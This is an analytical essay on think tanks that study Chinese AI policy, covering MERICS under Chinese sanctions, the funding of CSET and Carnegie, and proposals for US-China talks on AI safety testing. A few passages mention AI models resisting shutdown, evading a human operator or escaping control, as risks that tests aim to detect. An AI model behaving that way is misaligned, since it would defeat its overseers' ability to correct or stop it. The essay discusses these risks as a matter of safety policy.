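In *AI Entanglements* (November 2023), Arcesati, Chang and colleagues measured how closely European and Chinese AI researchers work together. They searched OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, by keyword and found 36,951 English-language papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at a Chinese institution and one at a European one. They took investment data from Crunchbase, a commercial database of company finance. They also contacted about 40 researchers, business people and other experts, and eight agreed to anonymous interviews.

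British institutions took part in 47% of the joint papers and German ones in about 12%. The papers mattered more to Europe than to China, and most of all to Britain.

| Share of AI papers with authors from both sides | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Of Europe's papers | About 5% | About 10% |
| Of China's papers in English | 6% | 8% |
| Of Britain's papers (with Chinese partners) | 11% | 21% |

Arcesati and colleagues found that many of the papers had military or surveillance uses, such as tracking targets or recognising people from their bodies. The Chinese government was by far the most common funder of the papers that disclosed their funding. Investment ties were much weaker, with investors from China and Hong Kong taking part in at least 1.2% of investments in European AI companies, and European investors in 3.7% of those in China. The researchers recommended assessing partners and projects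 more carefully, because a broad break would be unrealistic and Europe had things to learn from China.

The count of papers is less precise than a figure like 36,951 suggests. The most common subject label was quantum mechanics, with 10,329 papers, ahead of machine learning with 9,278. A paper can have several labels, but either the database labels papers badly or the keyword search included a lot of work that most people wouldn't call AI. The team also located authors by the headquarters of their institution, so a lecturer on a British university's Chinese campus may have counted as British. British universities with such campuses or partnerships had the most joint papers of any European institutions. The search also left out Chinese-language journals, where about 80% of papers by Chinese authors in 2020 exclusively appeared. None of these problems resulted from the sanctions.

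The second report, *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025), divides the AI supply chain into chips, the software frameworks developers use to build models, and the models themselves. It is based on government documents, company information, press reports, public code and model rankings. It found that the state gives most of its direct support to chips. A national chip fund had 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 340 billion in its third, announced in 2024. Big technology companies build the frameworks, and model developers get less direct help, mainly local government vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of their computing costs.

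Chips were the weakest part. Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20 chips in China in 2024, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips. Huawei's chips crashed often and, according to the report, were especially unsuitable for training large models. Chinese developers also preferred foreign frameworks. A search of Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, returned 684 results for Huawei's MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for two American-made rivals. But China was catching up in models, with five in the top 20 of a popular chatbot ranking in March 2025.

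The Gitee search is a good example of research that needs no access. Anyone can repeat it in a minute, and it is probably better evidence of what programmers use than anything a Huawei manager would tell a visitor. It's a crude measure, though, because a company can use a framework heavily without putting any code on a public site. The team had less evidence on chip production, and at one point cites "credible rumors" that Huawei had chips made in Taiwan in violation of American controls. The findings on chips also became dated quickly. By May 2026, according to the leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek considered Chinese chips good enough to use.

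### Whether the loss of access changed MERICS's conclusions

MERICS's work did not obviously become harsher after the sanctions, which suggests that they did not push the institute towards the hawks. The Global Times was already complaining about the institute's negative coverage four years before the sanctions, and the report on Chinese influence dates from that period too. Two and a half years after the sanctions, Arcesati and colleagues argued for keeping much of Europe's AI research with China, and they called China's participation in the 2023 British AI summit "an encouraging sign". In February 2026, the institute's director, Mikko Huotari, wanted the German chancellor to use a trip to China to prepare a "new normal" in relations, according to Table.Media's *MERICS director* (2026).

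After the sanctions, MERICS's themes shifted towards dependence and self-reliance. The 2025 report focuses on what China can produce without foreigners, and in its list of risks for 2026, MERICS warns that Europe should prepare for a China unwilling to make meaningful concessions. But Washington had restricted chip exports in 2022, and Beijing had responded by making self-reliance a priority. Any institute that advises European governments would have started writing about self-reliance even without the sanctions. Two German ministries also paid for the AI reports, and their funding could have affected the choice of subject as much as the sanctions did.

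One institute's history can't prove that losing access had an effect in either direction. MERICS changed its director in 2018, AI became a far bigger subject after ChatGPT, and the pandemic kept many other foreign researchers out of China for part of the same period. A better test would compare many analysts who lost access with many who kept it, on questions both groups had written about before 2021. So few people work on Chinese AI that this comparison may not be possible.

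MERICS and Carnegie both tried to explain why the CAC softened its rules on generative AI in 2023. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* says in half a sentence that the regulator was probably trying to help Chinese companies during a contest with the United States. Carnegie's Singer and Sheehan came to a similar conclusion, but their better contacts also let them describe how the change came about, including scholars' roundtables and quiet lobbying by Baidu.

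The groups also agree on Beijing's priorities. Chang and colleagues describe an industry turning towards specialised applications, which fits Sheehan's view that the Party sees AI as a tool. Arcesati doubted that Xi's remarks on loss of control showed a concern with alignment. Elmgren, Singer and Guest, who rely more on interviews, wrote in AI Frontiers that China puts development and growth ahead of frontier safety in both domestic and foreign policy. Some of this agreement arises because the groups read the same documents and each other's work. The MERICS paper on China's development model takes a figure on American investment from CSET and an argument about open research from Jeffrey Ding.

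MERICS is at a bigger disadvantage when the documents don't settle a question. The same paper described a government plan to link data centres across China so that developers could share scarce chips. It warned of bureaucratic infighting and left open whether companies would share with competitors. That caution has held up fairly well, since Transformer found no concerted effort to centralise computing power by spring 2026. But a researcher in Shenzhen could have asked the companies in 2023. MERICS can still arrange video calls or meet Chinese experts at conferences elsewhere, though a Chinese company might hesitate to help an institute that Beijing has accused of spreading lies.

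The Global Times was wrong that MERICS's research would dry up, and its prediction about the institute's influence also looks wrong. In 2026, MERICS was one of three institutes coordinating a network of European think tanks on China, according to the network's annual report (ETNC, 2026).

### What the sanctions did to the institute's standing

The sanctions made MERICS easier for hawks to trust. VOA (2021) reported that Matt Pottinger, formerly Donald Trump's deputy national security adviser, signed a statement of solidarity with the sanctioned scholars. Four scholars at CSIS, a Washington think tank, published a separate statement supporting MERICS. Hawks who quote MERICS can now add that Beijing tried to punish it, which sounds like a guarantee that the Berlin institute isn't softening its findings.

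Beijing considers MERICS biased and the sanctions justified. Valencia thought MERICS's offence was supporting the claim of genocide in Xinjiang, and that its defenders could have distanced themselves somewhat from that claim. A Chinese official can therefore dismiss a MERICS finding about chips by calling the institute biased, without addressing the finding itself.

Neither response shows whether the AI research is accurate. Beijing imposed the sanctions in retaliation in a dispute about Xinjiang, and the foreign ministry's statement did not mention AI. The sanctions show that MERICS had published things Beijing disliked, and they removed one reason for caution, because its analysts have little access left to protect. They may also have left some analysts with a grudge, though the AI reports show little sign of one. For example, Chang and colleagues describe China's 2017 goal as becoming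 a "major" centre of AI innovation, a milder translation than DigiChina's "primary".

Cooperation advocates could make more use of MERICS than they do. In 2023, Arcesati and colleagues at the institute wrote, in almost these words, that AI safety requires countries to work together. That statement would be more persuasive coming from an institute under Chinese sanctions than from a speaker at a Chinese conference, but MIRI's memo cites no MERICS work.

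### Researchers who still have a visa to lose

Benner thought the sanctions were aimed mainly at people who weren't on the list. By punishing one institute, Beijing could make other scholars wonder whether a critical article was worth the risk of being denied a visa. Una Bērziņa-Čerenkova, who ran a China studies centre in Riga and was about to start a fellowship at MERICS, told Quartz that access was a privilege China could withdraw from its critics. She had been going to China for 17 years and was coming to accept that she might not go again.

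The sanctions can also lead third parties to avoid the people sanctioned. The day after the announcement, Wang Yiwei of Renmin University predicted that many parties and businesses would stop cooperating with the sanctioned politicians, according to Global Times' *NO. 1 on China's sanction list, MEP Reinhard Bütikofer* (2021). Within days, Benner said that a European conference had withdrawn its invitation to one of the sanctioned researchers. He didn't name the organiser, so nobody else could check why the invitation was withdrawn.

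Self-censorship is hard to measure because a researcher who drops a subject leaves no record of doing so. Carnegie's work is some evidence that people who travel to China can still be critical about AI. Sheehan, for example, has written that China's AI rules do not protect citizens from the party-state. But AI regulation is a fairly safe subject, and Beijing encourages some foreign interest in it. A researcher waiting for a visa might be more careful about discussing the use of AI against Uyghurs. Arcesati and colleagues, who were not waiting for visas, discussed it in their introduction.

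Chinese scholars have more to lose than foreign ones. Valencia, who had dealt with Chinese academics for almost half a century, noticed formerly outspoken people becoming reluctant to meet Western colleagues, especially those who criticise China in public. China blocked the CSIS website after the think tank defended MERICS. American researchers told the South China Morning Post that access had tightened significantly since 2017 and that Chinese scholars were increasingly afraid to depart from the Party's position. Ryan Hass of Brookings said that candid conversations still happened but were "more circumscribed". A visa is therefore less useful than it used to be, which narrows the gap between MERICS and groups whose staff can travel to China.

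### Barriers on the Western side

Western governments have made contact harder too. In March 2025, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List. A listing generally means that officials see links to foreign military activity, and it bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with the institution or transferring technology to it. Elmgren, Singer and Guest point out that non-commercial contact remains legal but that the boundary is unclear in a technical field like AI, so the listing is sure to discourage people from such contact.

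The academy belongs to CnAISDA. Americans can presumably still talk informally with the academy's chairman, Huang Tiejun, about loss of control of AI, but the Entity List may restrict them from sending the academy an unpublished tool for testing whether a model resists shutdown. A cautious university lawyer might advise against both. There may be good security reasons for the listing, but it makes the academy's safety work harder for Americans to examine.

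In July 2026, the Pentagon extended a separate list of foreign research institutions it considers problematic. The list now has 130 entries, 88 of them in China, and the additions include Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to 任 (2026), in *China fordert Ende der US-Sanktionen gegen chinesische Forschungseinrichtungen*. The Pentagon said it wanted to stop unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of turning scientific cooperation into a weapon, but China's own list of banned scholars makes that complaint less convincing. The visiting members of the European Parliament met scholars at Fudan the same week.

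Chinese researchers also have trouble travelling to Germany. Germany rejects a markedly higher share of visa applications from Chinese scientists and students than of those from other countries, according to German press reports summarised in *Deutschland lehnt mehr Forschungsvisa aus China ab* (2026). Visits by Chinese experts to Berlin are among the few chances MERICS still has to talk to them in person.

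## Who funds the research and whether it looks neutral

A German foundation paid for just over half of MERICS's 2024 budget, and Beijing's sanctions did not affect that funding. The American groups rely more on American foundations and technology companies. One of those foundations, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), is worried about catastrophic risks from AI and has funded work at both CSET and Carnegie, so hawks and cooperation advocates have both relied partly on evidence it paid for.

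### What the groups disclose

Open Philanthropy published its grants individually, so the amounts are easy to find. Its *Georgetown University* covers the grant that launched CSET. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, published *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which covers the largest later grant to CSET, and *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, which covers a grant for Matt Sheehan's research. MERICS publishes a yearly summary of its income in *Transparency*.

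The other three groups' funding is harder to determine. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), DigiChina's home page, and SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a short biography of Concordia AI's founder, give no amounts.

| Group | Main known funders | Amounts and years | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie (Sheehan's AI projects) | Open Philanthropy | $597,717 over two years, apparently from March 2022; $443,732 over two years from April 2025 | No funders on the China AI Initiative's own page |
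| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $55 million (January 2019), $8 million (January 2021), $38.92 million (August 2021) | Exact size of most other gifts |
| MERICS | Stiftung Mercator; German government | €12 million for 2024–2028; €500,000 a year since 2024 | Size of each ministry's project funding |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | Schmidt Innovation Fund, its parent foundation | No amounts in its launch announcement | Budget |
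| DigiChina | Stanford hosts it | No amounts on its home page | Funders |
| Concordia AI | Unclear | None in its founder's biography | Funders and clients |

A group that names no funder on its home page is not necessarily hiding one. Concordia AI's founder calls it a "social enterprise", and it works as a consultancy, so some of its income may come from clients. If so, a list of its clients would be as useful as a list of its donors.

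Carnegie and CSET also publish donor lists sorted by gift size. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Annual Report* (2024), Google gave $550,000 to $999,999 in the year to June 2024, and OpenAI gave $100,000 to $249,999. OpenAI's money went to the technology programme, which runs the China AI Initiative with the Asia programme. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation at $1 million to $10 million, and Microsoft, Apple and Scale AI at below $200,000, but it doesn't give the years.

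These donor lists can mislead anyone who checks only one year. Open Philanthropy, the donor people argue about most, is missing from Carnegie's list for the year to June 2024, though its first grant to Sheehan's project probably ran until that March. It is also missing from CSET's list of gifts made in 2025. This is probably because both lists count only money given during the year and the foundation had paid earlier.

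### Safety money and the 2022 chip controls

The best-known complaint is that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI disasters, funded CSET, the think tank whose staff went on to design America's chip controls. Besides Chhabra, Transformer links Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, and Ben Buchanan, a member of its founding team, to the controls. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, another think tank that the article describes as influential, and helped pay for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

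This is awkward for cooperation advocates who think, as Jeffrey Ding does, that chip controls undermine cooperation on safety. Many of them share the foundation's worries about AI, and some depend on its grants.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its 2019 grant to CSET do not read like a plan for chip controls. It wrote that national security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority", and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. It also listed the risk that CSET would draw regulators to AI too early. CSET's staff reviewed this account before publication, so it isn't independent, but a foundation that wanted a technology blockade would have had little reason to write it.

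CSET also had unusual freedom in how it spent the money. According to CSET, when the total passed $100 million in 2021, then-director Dewey Murdick said researchers could pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. CSET says its agenda comes from its own staff and from policymakers' questions.

One goal of Open Philanthropy's original grant to CSET was to prepare people for "key roles within the policy community". By 2021, CSET advertised that its former staff worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office. Open Philanthropy knowingly paid for a centre that would supply the government with people, though it may not have chosen the policy.

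The foundation also carefully chose people who already shared its concerns, so it had little need to edit their reports. It praised Matheny for being unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and for broadly sharing its interest in doing as much good as possible. Helen Toner had been an analyst at the foundation before she helped start CSET.

The complaint is right about influence, but Transformer has no evidence that the foundation asked for chip controls. The people it names also had careers and opinions before CSET existed. Matheny, for example, had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation.

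Hawks could make a similar complaint about Carnegie. Open Philanthropy paid for an earlier project of Sheehan's on international AI governance, and a person who had overseen the foundation's grantmaking later became a visiting scholar at Carnegie. That person explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that the job at the foundation no longer involved much grantmaking. But CSET's three grants total nearly 100 times as much as Sheehan's two. Much of the difference is due to CSET being a think tank with dozens of staff, while Sheehan's grants were for single projects. Still, anyone who believes the foundation bought a friendly view of China has to explain why it spent so much more on a centre that hawks like to cite.

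### MERICS's governments and companies

The German government gave MERICS €500,000 in 2024, about an eighth of its budget. The Foreign Office, the Chancellery and the research and economy ministries also paid for projects that year, though MERICS doesn't say how much each one gave. The research ministry has also funded MERICS's China Tech Observatory. Since MERICS advises the same government, a sceptic could suspect it of repeating the government's existing views.

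The suspicion has some basis. In November 2023, Arcesati and colleagues recommended checking Chinese research partners more carefully without breaking off ties. Germany's China strategy, published four months earlier, also aimed to reduce risks without separating the two economies.

MERICS replies that clients, partners and members have no influence on its plans or results. Any institute would say so, and its funding history is better evidence. According to MERICS's *Advisory Board*, Stiftung Mercator was its only funder from 2013 to 2018. The Global Times was already attacking MERICS in 2017, so the institute's critical view of Beijing came before the government money. That money may still have influenced its choice of subjects, because a German ministry has an obvious reason to ask how far German researchers depend on Chinese partners.

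France, Japan, Britain and the European Commission also supported MERICS in 2024. Having several funders makes it less risky for MERICS to displease one of them, but they all worry about depending on China, so they are unlikely to influence it in very different ways.

Stiftung Mercator could put more pressure on MERICS than any ministry could. Wolfgang Rohe, who chairs the foundation's management board, is on MERICS's advisory board. In Stiftung Mercator's *German government supports Deutsch-Türkische Jugendbrücke and MERICS* (2024), Rohe welcomed the Foreign Office's money as "visible recognition" of the institute's work. The foundation's interest in AI policy is less obvious than a ministry's, which may be why fewer people ask about it.

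Company members are a smaller worry. A business that sells to China might want MERICS to avoid annoying Beijing, and members do get privileged access to its experts. But the 24 private members together paid about €132,000 in 2024, an average of €5,500 each. That was 3% of the budget and roughly a quarter of what the German government gives MERICS each year. MERICS is also under Chinese sanctions, so joining it would be an unlikely way to win goodwill in Beijing.

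Corporate money is a bigger issue in Washington. Google.org gave CSET at least $1 million in 2025. Google builds models that compete with Chinese ones, and it would benefit if officials believed America had to win an AI race with China.

### Money from China and its neighbours

Some members of Congress worry that Chinese money has reached American think tanks. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party asks its witnesses to disclose payments over the previous five years from Chinese government bodies and from companies in which the Chinese state owns at least 10%. When Eric Schmidt testified for the Special Competitive Studies Project in May 2023, he declared none (Schmidt (2023), in *Witness Disclosure Requirement*).

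Carnegie's donor list has a few weak connections to China. The Chinese subsidiaries of Intel and Mitsubishi each gave between $25,000 and $99,999 to Carnegie's China centre, which is now registered in Singapore. Their parent companies are American and Japanese. Yichen Zhang, who heads the investment firm CITIC Capital, is a Carnegie trustee but is not listed as a donor.

China's neighbours and rivals gave Carnegie more. Taiwan's representative office, Australia's defence department and the Korea Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $249,999 to its Asia programme, where Sheehan works. Japan's foreign ministry gave at least $2 million for work on nuclear weapons. If foreign money does bias Carnegie's research, bias against Beijing is at least as much of a concern as bias in its favour.

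Neither Carnegie nor CSET lists a Chinese government body as a donor. Their lists can't rule out such money, because both include anonymous donors. Carnegie says it rarely accepts anonymous gifts and that its board must approve them. Other think tanks accept much larger anonymous gifts. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026), for example, begins with one of at least $2 million. MERICS, which has the strictest published rule, refuses money from anti-democratic actors and anyone beholden to them.

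Accusations about Chinese money also circulate more widely. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, alleges that Chinese and Russian state media, American nonprofits aligned with the Communist Party, and a foreign billionaire's money have all fed opposition to data centres in the United States. The allegation concerns activists and politicians, not the China-watching groups. The institute may have an interest of its own, because bitcoin miners need large computing sites and a lot of electricity.

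### Whether funding predicts conclusions

Donors don't seem to determine what researchers find. Open Philanthropy has paid for work at both CSET and Carnegie, which disagree about one of the most important questions in the debate. CSET's annual report for 2025 credits William Hannas's team with showing that China is "aggressively pursuing artificial general intelligence", while Carnegie's Sheehan thinks the Party treats AI mainly as a tool.

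CSET's own staff also disagree. Toner, who now runs CSET, had pointed out that the summary of Xi's April 2025 remarks did not mention AGI, yet the same annual report contains both her letter to donors and the AGI claim. The disagreement probably has more to do with method than with funding. Hannas's team reads technical documents, in which scientists often discuss AGI, while Sheehan focuses on officials and the rules they write.

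Schmidt's money has also supported different approaches to China. One of his foundations is the parent of the hawkish Special Competitive Studies Project, and he gave CSET between $100,000 and $999,999 in 2025. In 2024, Carnegie thanked Schmidt Futures, another of his ventures, for supporting a dialogue on AI between Americans and Chinese. A donor can want both a strong lead over China and open communication with it, as Dario Amodei does.

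Nvidia is the clearest case of a donor getting something it would not have wanted. The company, which calls export controls on chips "misguided", gave CSET less than $15,000 in 2025. That November, a CSET analyst told CNBC that controls on chipmaking equipment were holding China back significantly. CSET also says its report on the Chinese army's suppliers informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. But the gift was too small to buy much influence, so we can't tell from this case what would happen if a donor on Open Philanthropy's scale objected to a report.

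The opposite test is to find groups that agree but have different funders. Kyle Chan of Brookings and Sheehan both say that Beijing cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI, but the Hewlett Foundation, the Ford Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Rockefeller Foundation fund both of their employers. Their funding is therefore not evidence that the two men reached their views separately, though they may well have.

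MERICS and Carnegie are a better pair to compare. MERICS gets most of its money from a German foundation and European governments, and its AI researchers have no known Open Philanthropy grant. Yet the two groups largely agree about Beijing's priorities and about why the CAC softened its 2023 rules. Their funding isn't completely separate, because the Robert Bosch Stiftung supports both. It gave Carnegie at least $550,000 in the year to June 2024, though the money was for general use.

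These few cases suggest that funding is a poor guide to what a group will conclude. They can't show that funding has no effect, because funders choose whom to support. If Open Philanthropy picked Sheehan because it liked his approach, his conclusions would suit the foundation even if it never contacted him again. A more revealing test would compare his articles from before the first grant with later ones on the same subjects, and MERICS's work from before and after the German government began its yearly payments.

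### Interests, topics and findings

People who complain about funding often treat three problems as one, though each needs different evidence. One is a conflict of interest, which exists when someone could gain from giving bad advice, even if the advice is good. Schmidt, for example, chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and closer ties with commercial suppliers. Later that year, he set up the Special Competitive Studies Project. In his 2023 disclosure, he reported "numerous investments" and positions at several companies, including Rebellion Defense, which makes software for the military. Schmidt may sincerely believe that America needs to spend more, but he would still have a conflict. The committee could see from his disclosure that he had one, but not how large it was, because he didn't list the investments.

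Funders can also influence which topics researchers study. The 2025 grant to Sheehan came from a call for proposals on the responsible governance of AI and pays for research on international governance and frontier AI companies. Grants like this lead to more papers on those subjects and perhaps fewer on, say, how Chinese hospitals use AI. Even if every paper is accurate, someone who reads them all could overestimate how much of Chinese AI policy is about frontier risk.

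The most serious charge is that funding led a researcher to a conclusion the evidence did not support. The public record on these groups contains no clear example. Proving one would take something like a draft that a donor had changed, or a run of mistakes that all favoured the same funder. CSET's label on the Chinese scholars' draft law was misleading, but it is hard to think of a donor who would have wanted that mistake.

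The groups have rules against such interference. In *Support Carnegie*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace promises that donors cannot approve drafts, choose who takes part in a project or influence findings. CSET asks employees to declare outside interests and can take them off a project, but it keeps the declarations in an internal register, so outsiders have to trust that managers act on them.

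### Critics who share the same funder

Some of the people who write about this money also receive it. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and also supports the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article still criticises the influence of CSET and RAND, which the foundation also funds, and mentions the foundation's close links with Anthropic. A publication trying to protect its funder would probably have left all of that out.

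But the article's main argument, that talk of a race makes the world less safe, is close to what Open Philanthropy wrote about arms races when it founded CSET. A writer can criticise some of a funder's grantees and still share the funder's worldview.

Transformer's disclosure also omits the foundation's support for Sheehan, whom the article quotes against the idea of a race. It does mention the foundation's support for CSET and RAND, which the article associates with that idea. Sheehan's two-year grant was still running when the article came out, so the disclosure didn't tell readers that the foundation was funding work on both sides of the argument.

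## Policy advice by the analysts and its effect on their credibility

The specialists who explain Chinese AI policy also advise Washington on how to respond to it, which can bias their work even if no donor interferes. An analyst who has publicly recommended a policy, such as talks with Beijing or chip controls, will be tempted to look for signs that it can work.

### "AI safety in parallel"

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In July, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposed a modest purpose for it, "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep building more powerful AI but also reduce the risks, because it considered reducing them essential to its own security, whatever the other did. Each government would make the most important decisions at home.

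Talks could help each side make its own systems safer, which matters to the other because an AI catastrophe could cross borders. Each side would also learn what precautions the other takes. Without that information, Sheehan argued, leaders in both countries will assume that their rival has given up on safety in order to win.

Sheehan mainly suggests that America and China exchange ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator. He admits that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, America should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to argue about each technique. If they thought direct exchanges were too risky, they could discuss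 testing in more general terms.

None of this depends on trust, and Americans shouldn't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". But Sheehan thinks people can often tell in conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, and that this helps predict what it might do.

He also rules out trading looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety. If Chinese officials want only that trade, he writes, "we should walk away". The table shows how each camp would probably react.

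| Part of the proposal | Hawks | Cooperation advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Each country acts for its own reasons | Would accept it, since America gives up nothing | Would accept it as a start |
| The two exchange testing methods | Would refuse details about weapons | Would welcome it |
| Nothing depends on trust | Would welcome it | Would mostly accept it, but want ways to verify promises |
| Chip controls are not up for bargaining | Would insist on it | Would disagree among themselves |
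| Binding agreements are only a "bonus" | Would be relieved | Would refuse to stop there if, like MIRI, they want a ban on superintelligence |

Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient". MIRI sees that insufficiency as the whole problem, because the two countries could exchange excellent tests and then both build a superintelligence.

Hawks would worry more about leaks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that testing AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involves sensitive national security information that a partner could learn. These tests would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe, so the most useful exchanges may be the hardest to get approved in Washington.

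Relying on self-interest also has a weakness. Sheehan and the hawks both see a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up worse off because each does what is best for itself. Sheehan's argument requires safety to be an exception. It partly is, since a Chinese model that escaped control could easily do its first damage in China. The argument is weaker for a model that criminals use mainly against foreigners.

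### Singer's case for narrow talks

Singer (2026) had made a similar case in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the day before Trump met Xi in May. Singer pointed out that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Singer added that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same, and that people anywhere could misuse a model from any country.

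Singer wanted the talks to cover only the most extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them. He thought the two sides could compare how they organise red teams, for example, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model or any specialist biological knowledge they feed into one. He wanted American negotiators to ask the AI companies what might give away secrets, while remembering that the companies have their own interests. Like Sheehan, he rejected "chips for safety", and he thought a grand bargain with China was neither realistic nor desirable.

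Singer argued that the moment was right because the recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". His example was the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose test results resembled Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The claim is stronger than Singer's own research supports. A year earlier, Singer and colleagues had described the Chinese experts most worried about catastrophe as a minority in AI policy, and one laboratory's tests do not show that the government now agrees with that minority. A short opinion article leaves little room for caveats, so the longer papers are a better source for Singer's evidence.

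Singer and Sheehan had both recommended the exchange of testing methods that Treasury Secretary Bessent expects. If it goes ahead, journalists and officials will ask Carnegie whether it is working, so the two men may soon have to judge their own advice. Sheehan's plan also gives a role to unofficial dialogues like the ones Singer organises, which gives Singer a small interest in the outcome that readers should know about.

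### Ding's dispute with Amodei

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company's success made chip controls "even more existentially important". Ding published a rebuttal the next month. The dispute resumed in May 2026, when Anthropic published a paper on competition with China and Ding, writing in ChinAI, listed seven of its assumptions that he considered unfounded.

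The argument depends most on timing. Amodei had once expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's new paper was about 2028. If AI will decide the contest between the two countries within two years, slowing China down for two years matters a great deal. If it takes ten years, China has time to build its own advanced chips, and the controls will have given it a reason to build them faster.

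Ding expects a long wait because earlier technologies of this kind spread slowly. He found that electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also thinks China is bad at getting businesses to adopt new technology. For instance, Chinese companies use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though the country has strong cloud providers.

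Ding also questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. Anthropic had argued that a close race discourages companies from acting responsibly. Ding cites a theoretical study of AI races, which found that when teams don't know one another's progress, adding teams makes the race less safe at low levels of capability but safer at higher ones.

A reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book replied that Ding wasn't taking seriously the chance that AI would improve massively in a short time. Ding had mentioned self-improving AI, but his main evidence was an OpenAI experiment with three engineers who, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. The reader's objection is stronger now because, by September, Amodei and TC260 were both writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Ding could still be right that armies and factories will take years to make good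 use of AI.

Neither man is neutral. Amodei's company competes with Chinese laboratories, and he said in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* "I'm not a China expert", a disclaimer Thompson also kept hearing. Ding is defending his own book's thesis, and he says the book "thoroughly debunks" the idea that China would win at adopting AI. He also complains that many people who could criticise Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to. Chhabra is one former official who has joined it.

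### Allen's harder line

Gregory Allen, who quoted both the competitive and the cooperative passages of China's 2017 plan, firmly supports chip controls. In his March 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he accepts that DeepSeek made genuine breakthroughs and that its success partly reflected failures in the early controls. He wants Washington to enforce the controls better, by preventing large-scale smuggling and stopping Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from producing a viable Chinese alternative. Ding might instead have taken the early failures as a reason to doubt the policy.

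In testimony to Congress the same year, Allen relied partly on what "government sources" had told him. Readers can't check those conversations or what Chinese policy advisers told Sheehan in private. Officials in Washington and advisers in Beijing have their own reasons for talking to a think tank.

Allen, Sheehan and Singer would all refuse to trade away the export controls, while Ding stresses their drawbacks. Reading Chinese sources evidently doesn't settle whether the controls are worth keeping. That depends largely on how soon AI will transform armies and economies and how well customs officers can catch smugglers, and Chinese policy documents contain little about either.

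### Writing with Chinese experts

Some analysts also publish with the people they study. Singer and Sheehan wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) with fourteen others, including Jing Zhao of Tsinghua University, Kai Jia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two staff members of Concordia AI. The paper considers whether AI safety is a "public good", meaning something that everyone can use without leaving less for others. It argues that companies and countries may spend too little on safety because each can benefit from what the others spend.

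A month later, Chinese regulators issued the safety standard that companies use to prepare a chatbot for filing. The Chinese text, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), names 贾开 (Jia Kai) and 赵静 (Zhao Jing) consecutively among 84 main drafters and lists both their universities as drafting organisations. They are almost certainly the same two people. China Media Project called them scientists when Colville pointed out the connection, but Zhao works in a school of public policy and Jia in one of international affairs. They may have had no part in the political test questions.

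A hawk could say that such collaboration compromises an analyst's judgement. People who hope to write together again have a reason to be polite about each other's work, and here that work includes a standard that puts "core socialist values" first. The subject of the paper also had backing in China. According to Singer and colleagues, Xue Lan, one of CnAISDA's leaders, led the drafting of an earlier paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. The idea suits Beijing because it makes it easier to present American restrictions on technology as selfish. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that such restrictions could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

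The opposing argument is that analysts can't learn much about Chinese policymaking without working with people like Zhao and Jia. Colville could find their names and the order of the 31 risks in a public document, but only someone who took part in the drafting can say which proposals the committee rejected and why. Sheehan had that kind of help with the rules protecting couriers. Refusing to work with anyone connected to the standard would also exclude a lot of people, since many leading universities and AI companies helped draft it.

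The paper does not seem to have made Singer and Sheehan uncritical. Seven months after it came out, they still expected control of political content to remain Beijing's top concern. In his July 2026 proposal, Sheehan wrote that many parts of China's system "run directly counter to core American values on free speech". As a precaution, the joint paper also avoided recommending specific policies and stated that "authorship does not imply agreement with every point".

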